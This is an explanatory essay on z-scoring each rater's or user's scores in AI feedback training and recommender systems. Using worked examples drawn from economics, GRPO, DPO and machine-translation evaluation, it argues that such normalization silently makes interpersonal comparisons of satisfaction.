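# Score normalization per rater and per user, and the comparisons between people it makes

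## What it means to compare two people's satisfaction

Score normalization is a step in preparing human feedback for training AI systems. Developers rescale each person's scores so that everyone's have the same average and spread, then combine them. The usual form, z-scoring, subtracts a person's mean from each of their scores and divides the result by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from their mean. Adding the rescaled scores of different people involves what economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility, a claim that one person's satisfaction, or gain in satisfaction, is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's. Economists and philosophers disagreed about such comparisons long before AI systems were trained on human feedback.

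Take two users who rate the same chatbot out of 100. Ines rarely goes above 40, and Walter rarely goes below 85. Suppose Ines's scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and Walter's average 91 with a standard deviation of 3. An engineer who wants to train on both sets z-scores each of them:

z = (x − m) / s

The normalized score is (x − m) / s, where x is a score, m is the mean of that person's scores and s is their standard deviation. Ines's 35 becomes (35 − 30) / 5 = 1, and Walter's 94 becomes (94 − 91) / 3 = 1. The two columns now look alike and the engineer can add them up.

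We can call Ines hard to please and Walter easy to please if we mean only that she gives low scores on average and he gives high ones. She may be a strict marker who likes the chatbot about as much as Walter does, or the chatbot may serve her badly. Either way, the engineer has treated a five-point improvement for her as equal to a three-point improvement for him, and it is not obvious what would make that true or false.

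### What one person's choices fix

In economics, a utility function assigns numbers to options to represent how a person ranks them. If Ines prefers a short answer to a long one, and a long one to a refusal, then the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking. So do 100, 2 and −7, because only the order matters. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, John Harsanyi (2008) calls such a function ordinal. It allows comparisons between the utility levels one person assigns to different situations, but not between the sizes of the differences between those levels. A cardinal utility function allows both.

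A bare ranking cannot yield a cardinal function, but choices among gambles can, provided they meet the consistency conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Harsanyi gives the derivation. Suppose Ines prefers a fair coin toss between A′ and B to a fair coin toss between B′ and A. Then

½u(A′) + ½u(B) > ½u(B′) + ½u(A),

and rearranging gives u(A′) − u(A) > u(B′) − u(B). The step from A to A′ is bigger for her than the step from B to B′. Her own behaviour shows which of two improvements matters more to her.

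Gambles can also measure how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Suppose Ines is indifferent between a long answer for certain and a gamble that gives her the short answer with probability 0.6 and a refusal otherwise. On a scale where the refusal is 0 and the short answer is 1, the long answer is then 0.6.

But the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we put the refusal at 20 and the short answer at 100, the long answer gets 68, and every gamble stays in the same order. More generally, we can replace u with a·u + b for any a above 0. This multiplies each gamble's expected utility by a and adds b, so the order doesn't change. Mathematicians call this a positive affine change, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. Ines's choices therefore can't distinguish u from a·u + b. They determine the relative sizes of the gaps between her utilities, but not the zero point, which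 b moves, or the unit, which a rescales.

The same holds for Walter, whose a and b are independent of hers. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* illustrates the consequence with an example in which Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

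The problem with adding up different people's utilities is the units. Suppose a developer must choose one default style, terse or chatty, for both users and has somehow obtained a cardinal utility function for each of them.

| | Terse | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Walter | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sum after doubling Walter's figures | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Doubling Walter's figures makes the chatty style win instead of the terse one, even though Walter would make exactly the same choices as before. Adding 10 to his figures raises both sums equally and cannot change the winner, so long as the sum covers the same people under both options. The winner depends on the exchange rate between the two scales, meaning how many of one person's points offset one of the other's. Neither person's choices can determine that rate. Here the terse style wins if a point on Walter's scale counts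 for less than 1.5 points on Ines's, and loses if it counts for more.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's priorities as a list of weights on the features of an outcome. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ordering of outcomes unchanged, so the method has to pick a scale. It makes either the weights or their squares add up to 1, depending on which is more convenient. The two conventions are equivalent for describing one person, but if different people's weights are added together, this choice made for convenience also affects whose priorities count for more. A person who cares about a single feature has the weights (1, 0) under both conventions. A person who cares equally about two has (0.5, 0.5) under the first and roughly (0.71, 0.71) under the second, so the second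 convention gives them about 41 percent more total weight than the person who cares about one.

### Levels and units

A level comparison concerns how well off two people are, such as whether Ines, with an average of 30, is worse served than Walter, with 91. A unit comparison concerns gains and losses, such as whether Ines gains as much from five of her points as Walter does from three of his. Most everyday comparisons are unit comparisons. In Harsanyi's example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. That friend need not be the happiest or the unhappiest of the group.

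Moral theories differ in which kind of comparison between people they need. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utilities, so it needs a common unit but not a common zero. John Rawls's principle is that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. Applying it to utility requires comparing people's levels of utility to find who is worst off, but not weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

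The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains the difference by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. If each person's function W can be replaced by a·W + b, with a and b chosen separately for each person, there is no common scale and comparisons between people are meaningless. If everyone must share the same a but can have a different b, unit comparisons, which compare one person's gain or loss with another's, become meaningful, and so do sums. Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen worked out how little a collective decision rule can achieve in the first case.

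Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts that each person's utility is cardinal, and that levels are comparable between people, must also accept that units are comparable. If Ines in one situation is exactly as well off as Walter in another, and the same is true of a second pair of situations at a different level, then the difference in utility between her two situations equals the difference between his. This determines how the rest of their scales line up. Comparable units don't imply comparable levels, because two scales can have a common unit without a common zero.

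Z-scoring affects both. Centring, the first step, subtracts each person's mean, which gives Ines and Walter the same average whether or not the chatbot serves them equally well. A developer who wanted to help the worst-served user first could no longer identify that user from average scores. Dividing by the standard deviation then sets the unit.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins denied that any science could compare two people's satisfaction. He was criticising a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the first to the second raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that one person values additional units of a good less and less, but thought it a mistake to extend this idea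 across persons. If two observers disagree about what A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, they have nothing to check. A and B may each insist on having more, and examining their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". Western democracies assume, for taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins accepted this assumption as a convention but objected to presenting it as a finding. If somebody from another civilisation claimed that members of a higher caste enjoy their incomes ten times as much as everyone else, he thought one could be indignant but could not refute the claim. In a 1938 comment, available in a 1997 collection as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of the dispute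 as "very slender". But most economists came to accept his position, according to the essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

Harsanyi answered that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in another's place. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024) describes the observer as imagining living the other person's life and adopting that person's preferences completely. Harsanyi wrote the utility of person i in position A as V(A, R), where R lists everything about i's genes, education and experience that explains i's tastes. Since R accounts for all the differences between people, V is the same for everyone. Comparing Ines with Walter then means estimating V twice, once for her circumstances and character and once for his. Harsanyi admitted that nobody knows V at all well and that the estimates will often be wrong,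 especially across cultures, but he held that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. He also thought some cases might be hopeless. When people claim great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may have no way of telling real delight from self-deception.

This reply has a gap, because an observer who takes over Ines's preferences takes over a utility function whose unit is still arbitrary. Harsanyi proposed conversion ratios to put everyone's functions into one common unit. Gandjour, following earlier critics, objects that such ratios produce a uniform scale without capturing how intense anybody's preferences are. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) examine preferences over situations whose description includes the preferences of the person in them. They find the idea easier to make sense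 of than others had supposed, but do not think it a promising way to defend the theory that well-being consists in getting what one prefers.

On either view, the engineer needs more than two columns of scores to set the exchange rate between Ines and Walter. If Robbins is right, the rate is a convention that somebody has to adopt and defend. If Harsanyi is right, it is an estimate, and the evidence for it includes facts about what Ines and Walter are like as people, which the scores do not contain.

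### Feedback training and the two roles of a rater

The scores feed a kind of training that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as a pipeline from human judgments to a learned objective and then to a policy. The two main forms of judgment are rating a response on a scale, as Ines and Walter do, and picking the better of two responses. A single pairwise choice shows which response the annotator prefers, if either, but not by how much. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) writes it as a function that equals 1 if the annotator prefers the second response, −1 if the annotator prefers the first, and 0 if the annotator is indifferent.

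Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is as a single number. They then adjust the policy, which is the language model viewed as a rule that gives every possible response some probability. In *The Sign Estimator* (2025), the new policy maximizes users' expected utility minus a penalty for differing from a reference policy. Many training algorithms adjust the policy by sampling responses and computing an advantage for each, which is its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the average reward for a prompt, say 0.5, a response that earns 0.8 has an advantage of 0.3 and becomes more probable, while one that earns 0.4 has an advantage of −0.1 and becomes somewhat less probable. Per-person rescaling can be applied to the raw ratings or to the rewards used to compute the advantage. In both cases it affects how much each person's opinion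 influences the policy.

*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses when evaluators disagree, uses the standard z-score. For each prompt and each scorer, it subtracts the mean of all that scorer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. The stated reason is that scorers may differ "in scale and offset", so normalization is needed "to make aggregation meaningful". A positive affine change never alters one scorer's ranking of responses, so the step can be omitted when there is only one scorer, as *DARC* notes. The rescaling matters when several scorers' numbers are combined into one total.

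The scorers in *DARC* are reward models, though, and shrinking a reward model's scale wrongs nobody. Whether shrinking Ines's or Walter's scale would wrong them depends on what their scores represent.

Scores might be readings from instruments that all measure the same thing. On this view, a response has some quality q, and a rater's score is a·q + b plus noise, where a and b describe how that rater uses the scale. Raters then differ like two thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. If both have recorded the same days, z-scoring brings their readings into line without favouring either. *BA-DPO* (2026) applies a version of this view to training on pairwise choices, with one reward function for all annotators and a personal bias term for each. Even with a shared reward function, one can estimate from the votes only how annotators' biases differ from one another, not the average bias,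 because the model could fold that average into the reward and predict every vote just as well.

The scores might instead express interests. Raters are then stakeholders, people whom the system will affect and who may want different things from it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats each annotator as a voter and each pairing of a prompt with a response as a candidate. On this view, Ines wants terse answers, Walter wants chatty ones, and neither is wrong, because there is no common q that both their scores measure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* argues that where annotators inherently disagree, training a reward model "becomes a form of preference aggregation" and is not only statistical estimation.

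Voting theory has long included both pictures. In the eighteenth century, Nicolas de Condorcet proved that if jurors judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right about a defendant's guilt, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. The theorem treats jurors as instruments for detecting a fact. Citizens deciding whether to spend money on a park or a library may want different things, so it would be odd to treat the losing side as faulty instruments.

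Whether raters are better seen as instruments or stakeholders depends partly on the task. They are close to pure instruments when they score answers to arithmetic problems, and a developer can check the normalized scores against the right answers. They are mostly stakeholders when they judge tone, length or political slant, where there are no right answers to check against. The z-score formula is the same in both cases. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for differences in how instruments use the scale, at least when the raters have seen comparable responses, but for stakeholders it sets how much one person's satisfaction counts relative to another's. A good deal of real feedback mixes the two. When Ines gives 35 to an answer about back pain, her single score may reflect both a mistake about dosage, which Walter should also have marked down, and a breezy manner that Walter happens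 to like.

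## How z-scoring sets each person's weight

Suppose a developer must choose one of three responses, A, B or C, as the default for every user. Ana, Amy and Ben have each scored the responses out of 100. Ana and Amy gave identical scores, and Ben prefers the response they like least.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92 | 90 | 85 | 89 | 2.94 |
| Amy | 92 | 90 | 85 | 89 | 2.94 |
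| Ben | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 21.60 |
| Sum of raw scores | 204 | 210 | 240 | | |
| Sum of z-scores | 1.11 | 0.22 | −1.33 | | |

C wins easily on raw scores, but after z-scoring A wins and C comes last. For response A, Ana's z-score is (92 − 89) / 2.94 = 1.02, Amy's is the same, and Ben's is (20 − 40) / 21.60 = −0.93, for a total of 1.11. These standard deviations use the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three. The sample formula divides by two, which would shrink all nine z-scores by the same factor, so A would still win.

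### Where the weight comes from

Write uᵢ(y) for the raw score that person i gives response y, mᵢ for that person's mean and σᵢ for their standard deviation. The sum of the z-scores for y is

Σ (uᵢ(y) − mᵢ) / σᵢ = Σ uᵢ(y) / σᵢ − Σ mᵢ / σᵢ.

The last term doesn't contain y, so it is the same for A, B and C (about 62.3 in the example) and can't affect which of them wins. The response with the highest sum of z-scores is therefore the one with the highest sum of raw scores after each person's scores are multiplied by 1/σᵢ. Subtracting each person's mean has no effect on the choice, and only the division by σᵢ determines how much one person's scores count relative to another's.

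Ana's weight is 1/2.94, or 0.340, and Ben's is 1/21.60, or 0.046, so one of Ana's points offsets about 7.3 of Ben's. If the developer switches from A to C, Ana and Amy lose 7 points each and Ben gains 50. Counted one for one, the gain of 50 outweighs the loss of 14. With z-score weights, those 14 points count as much as about 103 of Ben's, so the switch looks bad. Anyone who thinks a point of Ana's or Amy's is worth less than 50/14, or about 3.6, of Ben's points should pick C, and anyone who thinks it is worth more should pick A. B is never the best choice, however their points are weighed against Ben's.

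Centring can change how responses rank unless the same people score every one. Suppose only Ana had scored A and only Ben had scored C, and the developer knew their means from earlier ratings. A has the higher raw score, 92 to 70, but after centring C is ahead, 30 to 3.

Raw sums are also biased, which is the argument for dividing by σ. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that a rule maximizing total utility favours the people with the most magnified utilities, and compares normalizing to giving each voter one vote. If Ben doubled the spread of his scores, his influence on a raw sum would double, but his z-scores would stay the same because his σ would double too.

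In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into Japanese using two automatic scorers, one for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated the raw sum, and one model wrote easier and easier text until it stopped using Japanese characters. When the researchers z-scored each scorer's output before adding, that model's accuracy score was 0.66 instead of 0.60. A separate judge model rated its translations above those of the untrained model 68.8 percent of the time, against 35.6 percent with the raw sum. The separate judge let the researchers check which exchange rate worked better, but nobody has an equivalent check for Ana and Ben.

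Some developers want the numerical stability of standardized scores without changing the exchange rates. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) centres each component of a robot's reward, then divides them all by one shared number so that their sum has a variance of one. Standardizing each component separately would erase their relative scale, which the designers wanted to keep. The same method would divide all of Ana's, Amy's and Ben's scores by about 15.7, and C would still win.

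In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay for one response to replace another, and collected answers on more than 25,000 pairs. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They then divided each labeller's answers by that labeller's standard deviation, reasoning that multiplying or dividing the reward by any constant loses nothing. That is true when the constant is the same for everybody. But with a separate constant for each labeller, a dollar from someone whose answers have a standard deviation of $1 counts as much as ten dollars from someone whose answers have a standard deviation of $10.

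Whitfill and Slocum could reply that they interpret the preference they are estimating as the developer's, with the labellers serving as instruments for measuring it. They also report that the pooled answers form a single smooth peak after normalization, and take this as a sign that differences between labellers don't cause problems in aggregate. But the pooled answers would form the same peak if one labeller cared ten times as much as another.

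### When some people supply more data

Training usually sums one term per rated sample, so people who rate more samples count more. If person i rates nᵢ samples, they contribute nᵢ times their average z-score to the total, and the weight on their average raw score becomes nᵢ/σᵢ.

Suppose Ben rates three times as many samples as Ana or Amy, with the same pattern of scores. The totals become −0.74 for A, −0.71 for B and 1.45 for C, so C wins again. C would also win if Ben rated only a little more than twice as many samples. Z-scoring gives each standardized rating equal weight, so a heavy user has more influence on the totals. A developer can remove the effect of nᵢ by averaging each person's z-scores before adding them, or by sampling everyone equally often.

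### Narrow and wide scorers

Another rater, Dora, gives A, B and C scores of 20, 21 and 22, so her mean is 21 and her standard deviation is 0.82. She is even harder to please than Ben, but z-scoring enlarges the differences between her scores and shrinks the differences between his, so one of her points offsets about 26 of his.

The distance between A and C is 50 points for Ben, 7 for Ana and 2 for Dora. In z-scores it is 2.31, 2.38 and 2.45. Dividing by each person's standard deviation shrinks Ben's difference and magnifies Dora's until they are nearly the same size. It also raises Ana's and Amy's weight relative to Ben's because their scores lie close together. This doesn't depend on a low average, since Ana and Amy are both easy to please.

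With Dora included, the z-score totals are −0.11 for A, 0.22 for B and −0.10 for C, so B wins. If she had given 22, 21 and 20 instead, A would win with 2.34. Many people's scores on a 100-point scale could easily vary by that much within a few days. C leads the raw totals by about 30 points in both cases.

Noise makes this worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true utility plus noise. Normalizing gives the combination a variance of one, however much of it is noise. If Dora is really indifferent between the three responses and her scores differ by whim, her normalized scores still have the same variance as those of Ben, who strongly prefers C. The paper examines normalization within each prompt, not within each person, but the algebra is the same. Omitting the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and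 the diversity of the model's answers when the rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise.

Training follows the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the objective fastest, and has to estimate it from samples. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the squared error of the normalized estimate. If the variance of the rewards falls to a quarter and the noise stays the same, this bound becomes four times as large.

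Dividing by σ can also suppress noise when noise is what spreads the scores out. In another experiment, Ichihara and colleagues gave an agent three rewards with the same underlying value and added noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also made the second reward partly oppose the first. With methods that added the raw rewards, the agent learned the two less noisy ones slowly or not at all, while z-scoring each reward first let it learn all three. Dividing by σ therefore helps if the scorer with the wider spread is the noisier one, but it hurts if the scorer with the narrower spread is noisier, and a developer can't tell which is true from the standard deviations of their scores.

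When there are only two scores, z-scoring erases the size of the preference between them. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and z-scores their rewards. With two responses per prompt, the better one always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so rewards of 90 and 10 have the same effect as rewards of 90 and 89.

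### What "equal gradient weight" means

Per-person normalization gives each person's advantages the same variance per sample, which developers sometimes loosely describe as giving everyone equal weight in the gradient. Over the three responses, the squares of each person's z-scores add up to 3. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), moral theories vote on an agent's actions. One of the voting schemes makes the squares of each theory's votes add up to the same total, which is equivalent to this normalization under some simplifying assumptions.

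*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes this geometrically. Ana's scores are a point in space, (92, 90, 85). Someone indifferent between the responses would give them all the same score, such as (89, 89, 89), and would not affect the choice. Ana's distance from the nearest such point is 5.1 and Ben's is 37.4. The ratio is again 7.3, because this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Z-scoring rescales each person's scores so that everyone is the same distance from indifference.

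Advantages can have equal variance and still differ in average size. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) propose z-scoring rewards within groups of users who share a preference, and say that this brings "equitable gradient contributions". Their example has three groups whose responses pass a test with probability ρ equal to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Ordinary GRPO gives these groups an average absolute advantage of 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00, and they present this as an imbalance that the new method corrects. But each group in the example has mean ρ and standard deviation √(ρ(1 − ρ)), so the new formula gives exactly the same advantages. The variance is 1 in all three groups, yet at ρ = 0.9 a pass has an advantage of only 0.33 and a failure has −3.

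The gradients also differ in length. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model to show that, for problems with one correct answer, the length of a problem's gradient is at most a constant times the variance of its reward. After division by σ, this limit is still proportional to σ, so it is 40 percent lower for a problem the model solves a tenth of the time than for one it solves half the time. The actual length also depends on how changes in the parameters affect the probabilities of good and bad responses, which the scores do not determine.

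A person's influence over the result also depends on how much their tastes overlap with other people's. Ichihara and colleagues prove that if several rewards are uncorrelated, z-scoring makes each of them equally correlated with the total. With three rewards, the correlation is 0.58. Ana, Amy and Ben's scores are far from uncorrelated. Across A, B and C, Ana's and Amy's scores each have a correlation of 0.996 with the total of the z-scores, while Ben's have a correlation of −0.98. With the raw total, Ben's correlation is 0.999 and Ana's is −0.99. Z-scoring therefore shifts near-complete control from Ben, whose scores are the most spread out, to Ana and Amy, who agree. If Amy leaves, A still wins, but only by 0.09 to 0.03.

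Final satisfaction is also unequal. With A as the default, Ana and Amy get a response they score at 92, and Ben gets the one he likes least.

### Different outputs for different users

So far everyone has received the same response, but a personalized system can give A to Ana and Amy and C to Ben. If it can serve each of them without affecting the others, the best outcome is the same for any positive weights the developer uses, and 1/σ only determines how fast the system learns each person's preference.

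Ge and colleagues describe this effect across problems rather than people. Dividing a problem's advantages by σ also divides its gradient by σ, so each problem effectively gets its own step size. They trained a small model on school mathematics, where the problems, unlike users, have no interests that could conflict. On the harder problems, it reached 87.1 percent accuracy with a separate standard deviation for each problem, 85.3 percent with one shared by the whole batch and 84.2 percent with no division. With a larger model that already solved most of its training problems, they found no clear difference between the three. For users, learning speed still matters if training stops early, because those with low weights may not have caught up.

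Usually one set of parameters has to serve everyone, and a change that helps one user can hurt another. For example, an update might raise Ana's expected score by 1 point and lower Ben's by 5. On raw scores the net effect is −4, so training moves the parameters the other way. On z-scores it is 0.34 − 0.23 = 0.11, so training makes the change. The weights therefore determine whose score improves at the other's expense. At the extreme, a model too small to tell users apart must give them all the same response, as in the original example.

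Ge and colleagues found that the gradients for different problems were nearly perpendicular at the start of training, so a step for one problem hardly affected another, but became increasingly entangled as training went on. If the same happens with users, 1/σ could act mostly as a learning rate at first and later as a way of settling conflicts between users. The optimizer won't remove this effect, because, as Ge and colleagues note, AdamW, a standard optimizer, largely absorbs a factor common to all gradients but not their relative weights. In their setup, with pass-or-fail rewards and eight samples per problem, normalization could weight one problem at most 1.5 times as heavily as another, compared with 7.3 times for Ana and Ben.

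### A penalty for leaving the reference model

The penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, changes the effect of σ. This happens even when each user has a separate policy and nobody's output affects anyone else. With the penalty, training for user i maximizes the expected z-score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference probabilities. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

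*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution for a general reward. It rewrites the objective as the divergence between the policy and a particular target distribution, plus a term that the policy can't change. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the target is the optimum. With z-scores as the reward,

πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(uᵢ(y) / (βσᵢ)).

The mean mᵢ drops out again because it multiplies the figure for every response by the same factor. The effective penalty on the raw scale is βσᵢ, so it is higher for people whose scores vary more.

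Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The table compares training on raw scores at β = 10 with training on z-scores at β = 1.

| | A | B | C | Expected raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 89.0 |
| Ana, raw scores | 43.2% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 89.8 |
| Ana, z-scores | 62.5% | 31.7% | 5.8% | 91.0 |
| Ben, reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0 |
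| Ben, raw scores | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% | 69.0 |
| Ben, z-scores | 7.9% | 12.5% | 79.6% | 61.1 |

Training on raw scores gives Ana and Ben the same effective penalty of 10. Ana's policy is barely personalized, while Ben almost always gets his favourite. Z-scoring lowers Ana's effective penalty to 2.94 and raises Ben's to 21.60. Compared with training on raw scores, Ana gains 1.2 points and Ben loses 7.9. Each now gets their favourite between ten and eleven times as often as their least favourite.

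A developer could lower β for Ben alone, so Ana's gain doesn't cause his loss here. But if the developer chooses one β to keep the average departure from the reference model within a limit, more departure for Ana leaves less for Ben, and σ determines how much each gets.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that real training only approximates this formula. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's penalty behaves more like the divergence measured in the opposite direction, which leads to a different optimum. GRPO also recalculates σ from the current model's responses, so the weights change as the model improves.

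Recalculating σ changes the objective. For pass-or-fail rewards, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that an idealized GRPO maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, whereas plain training maximizes the success rate. If a developer recalculated σ for each user in this way, raising one user's success rate from 89 to 99 percent would count about 2.4 times as much as raising another's from 50 to 60. A rise from 1 to 11 percent would count as much as the rise from 89 to 99. The extra weight would therefore go to both the best-served and the worst-served users.

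## Strict scoring or real dissatisfaction: what ratings can reveal

Z-scoring takes a person's weight from the standard deviation of their scores, so the weight is only as sound as the explanation for that number. Walter's scores may lie close together because he squeezes every answer into the top of the scale, or because the answers really are much alike to him. Ines's average of 30 may come from strict marking or from bad answers. The model of raters as instruments can keep these possibilities apart if each person's own experience takes the place of the common quality:

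score = b + a × e + noise

Here e is how good a response was for that person, on a scale that works the same way for everybody. The offset b and the slope a again describe how the person uses the rating scale. A strict marker has a low offset, and someone who uses little of the rating scale has a small slope.

Without noise, every row of this table gives Ines an average score of 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and Walter an average of 91 with a standard deviation of 3.

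| What differs | Ines: offset, slope | Ines's experience: mean, SD | Walter: offset, slope | Walter's experience: mean, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only scale use | 0, 0.5 | 60, 10 | 73, 0.3 | 60, 10 |
| Only experience | 0, 1 | 30, 5 | 0, 1 | 91, 3 |
| Scale use and average experience | −10, 0.5 | 80, 10 | 76, 0.3 | 50, 10 |

If only scale use differs, z-scoring compares Ines and Walter correctly, because five of her points and three of his both stand for 10 units of experience. If only experience differs, a point means the same for both of them, and z-scoring wrongly gives Walter's points five thirds of the weight of hers. If scale use and average experience both differ, as in the last row, z-scoring again weights their points correctly, but centring hides the fact that Ines, who gives the lower scores, is better served.

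The ratings fit all three rows equally well. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between them, because they would only make each person's mean and standard deviation more precise. Those two numbers can't determine the model's four unknowns for each person: the offset, the slope, and the average and spread of the person's experience.

The algebra shows what z-scoring does about this. A person's mean score is b + a·ē, where ē is their average experience, and their standard deviation is a·σₑ, where σₑ is the spread of their experience. Putting both into the z-score formula gives

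z = (e − ē) / σₑ.

The formula no longer contains the offset and slope, as the engineer wanted. But it now measures each response against that person's average experience, in units of the spread of their experiences. Two people's z-scores are comparable only if their experiences have the same average and spread, so z-scoring in effect attributes the whole difference between Ines and Walter to how they use the scale.

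Economists who study happiness surveys have the same difficulty. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call it the "fundamental identification problem of scale use". People differ both in their lives and in how they report on them, and the survey records only the report. Benjamin and colleagues reject standardizing each respondent's answers because it confuses differences in scale use with real ones. Economists who follow the same people over several years often subtract each person's average instead. That removes a constant offset but leaves differences in slope and any change in a person's scale use over time.

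### Normalized ratings in recommender systems

Developers of recommender systems normalized ratings per person long before anyone trained a chatbot on feedback. In collaborative filtering, a system predicts how a user will rate a film from the ratings of users with similar tastes. *recommenderlab* (2022), which describes a software package for testing such systems, gives the usual reason for normalizing first as removing the "individual rating bias" of users who consistently rate lower or higher than others. Calling this bias assumes that a low average comes from how a user applies the scale rather than from real dissatisfaction.

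*Trust your neighbors* (2021), a survey of these methods, explains the division by the standard deviation with two users who both average 3 out of 5. The first alternates between 1 and 5, and the second always gives 3. According to the survey, a 5 from the second user is more exceptional and so reflects greater appreciation. Suppose the second user has given nineteen 3s and one 5. That 5 has a z-score of 4.4, while a 5 from the first user has a z-score of 1. The second user may have loved that film more than four times as much, relative to an average film. Or they may have watched nineteen forgettable films and one decent one, while the first user loves half of what they see and hates the rest.

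A recommender usually doesn't need to know whether low ratings reflect strict scoring or real dissatisfaction. It typically converts its prediction back to the user's own scale, so a normalized prediction of 0.6 becomes 33 for Ines and 92.8 for Walter. It then sorts the films for each of them separately, without adding Ines's score to Walter's, and the developer can check both predictions against what they later say. The same normalization matters much more in feedback training, which adds different people's normalized scores into one total.

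Some developers want a stronger correction. *Flatter is better*, a 2019 paper on recommenders, points out that some users spread their ratings over the whole scale while others use a small part of it, and that the common normalizations don't fully compensate for this. It proposes replacing each rating with a percentile, its position among that user's own ratings. Percentiles can remove differences in how people's ratings are distributed, beyond their average and spread, whatever the cause of those differences. A user who truly finds most films dreadful and a few wonderful therefore ends up looking much like everyone else.

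### When people rate different things

People's experiences can also differ because the developer, or chance, gave them answers of different quality to rate. Suppose Rosa and Karl use the scale in exactly the same way. Rosa rates three answers from a good model at 80, 84 and 88, and Karl rates three from a poor model at 40, 44 and 48. After z-scoring, both sets of scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the two models tie.

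*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) describes a case with even less data, in which two reviewers each score a different conference paper. If their scales may differ in any way, the higher score could come from a better paper or a more lenient reviewer. Chatbot users are closer to this case than to a panel of judges, because each user rates answers to their own prompts, and two users may have no rated response in common. If Ines writes in a language the chatbot handles badly, her low average is evidence of a fault the developer would like to find, and centring her ratings removes that evidence.

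Machine translation has the best-documented example. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues collected judgments of translations from online workers on a continuous scale and tested ways of screening out careless workers without using expert judgments. In a later article, they reported that their method was substantially better at finding significant differences between translation systems. WMT, an annual conference where research groups submit systems for ranking, made this kind of scoring its main method in 2017. Its organisers z-scored each assessor's 0–100 scores.

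At first the organisers tried to fill every batch of 100 translations with the same proportion from each system, so that a harsh annotator would affect all the systems equally. They also knew that annotators adjust their use of the scale to the general quality of what they see, and mixing the systems averaged this out. But in 2019 WMT began asking annotators to score sentences within whole documents, each translated by one system. With ten or more systems and long documents, a batch often couldn't include every system.

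*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows that the z-score for a given raw score can change with the other translations in the batch, even if the annotator is no stricter or more lenient. An annotator who gives four sentences 25, 50, 50 and 75 has a mean of 50, so a score of 50 becomes 0. If the batch instead contains a deliberately damaged translation and the scores are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the same 50 becomes 0.39. If it contains an excellent human translation and the scores are 25, 50, 75 and 100, the 50 becomes −0.39.

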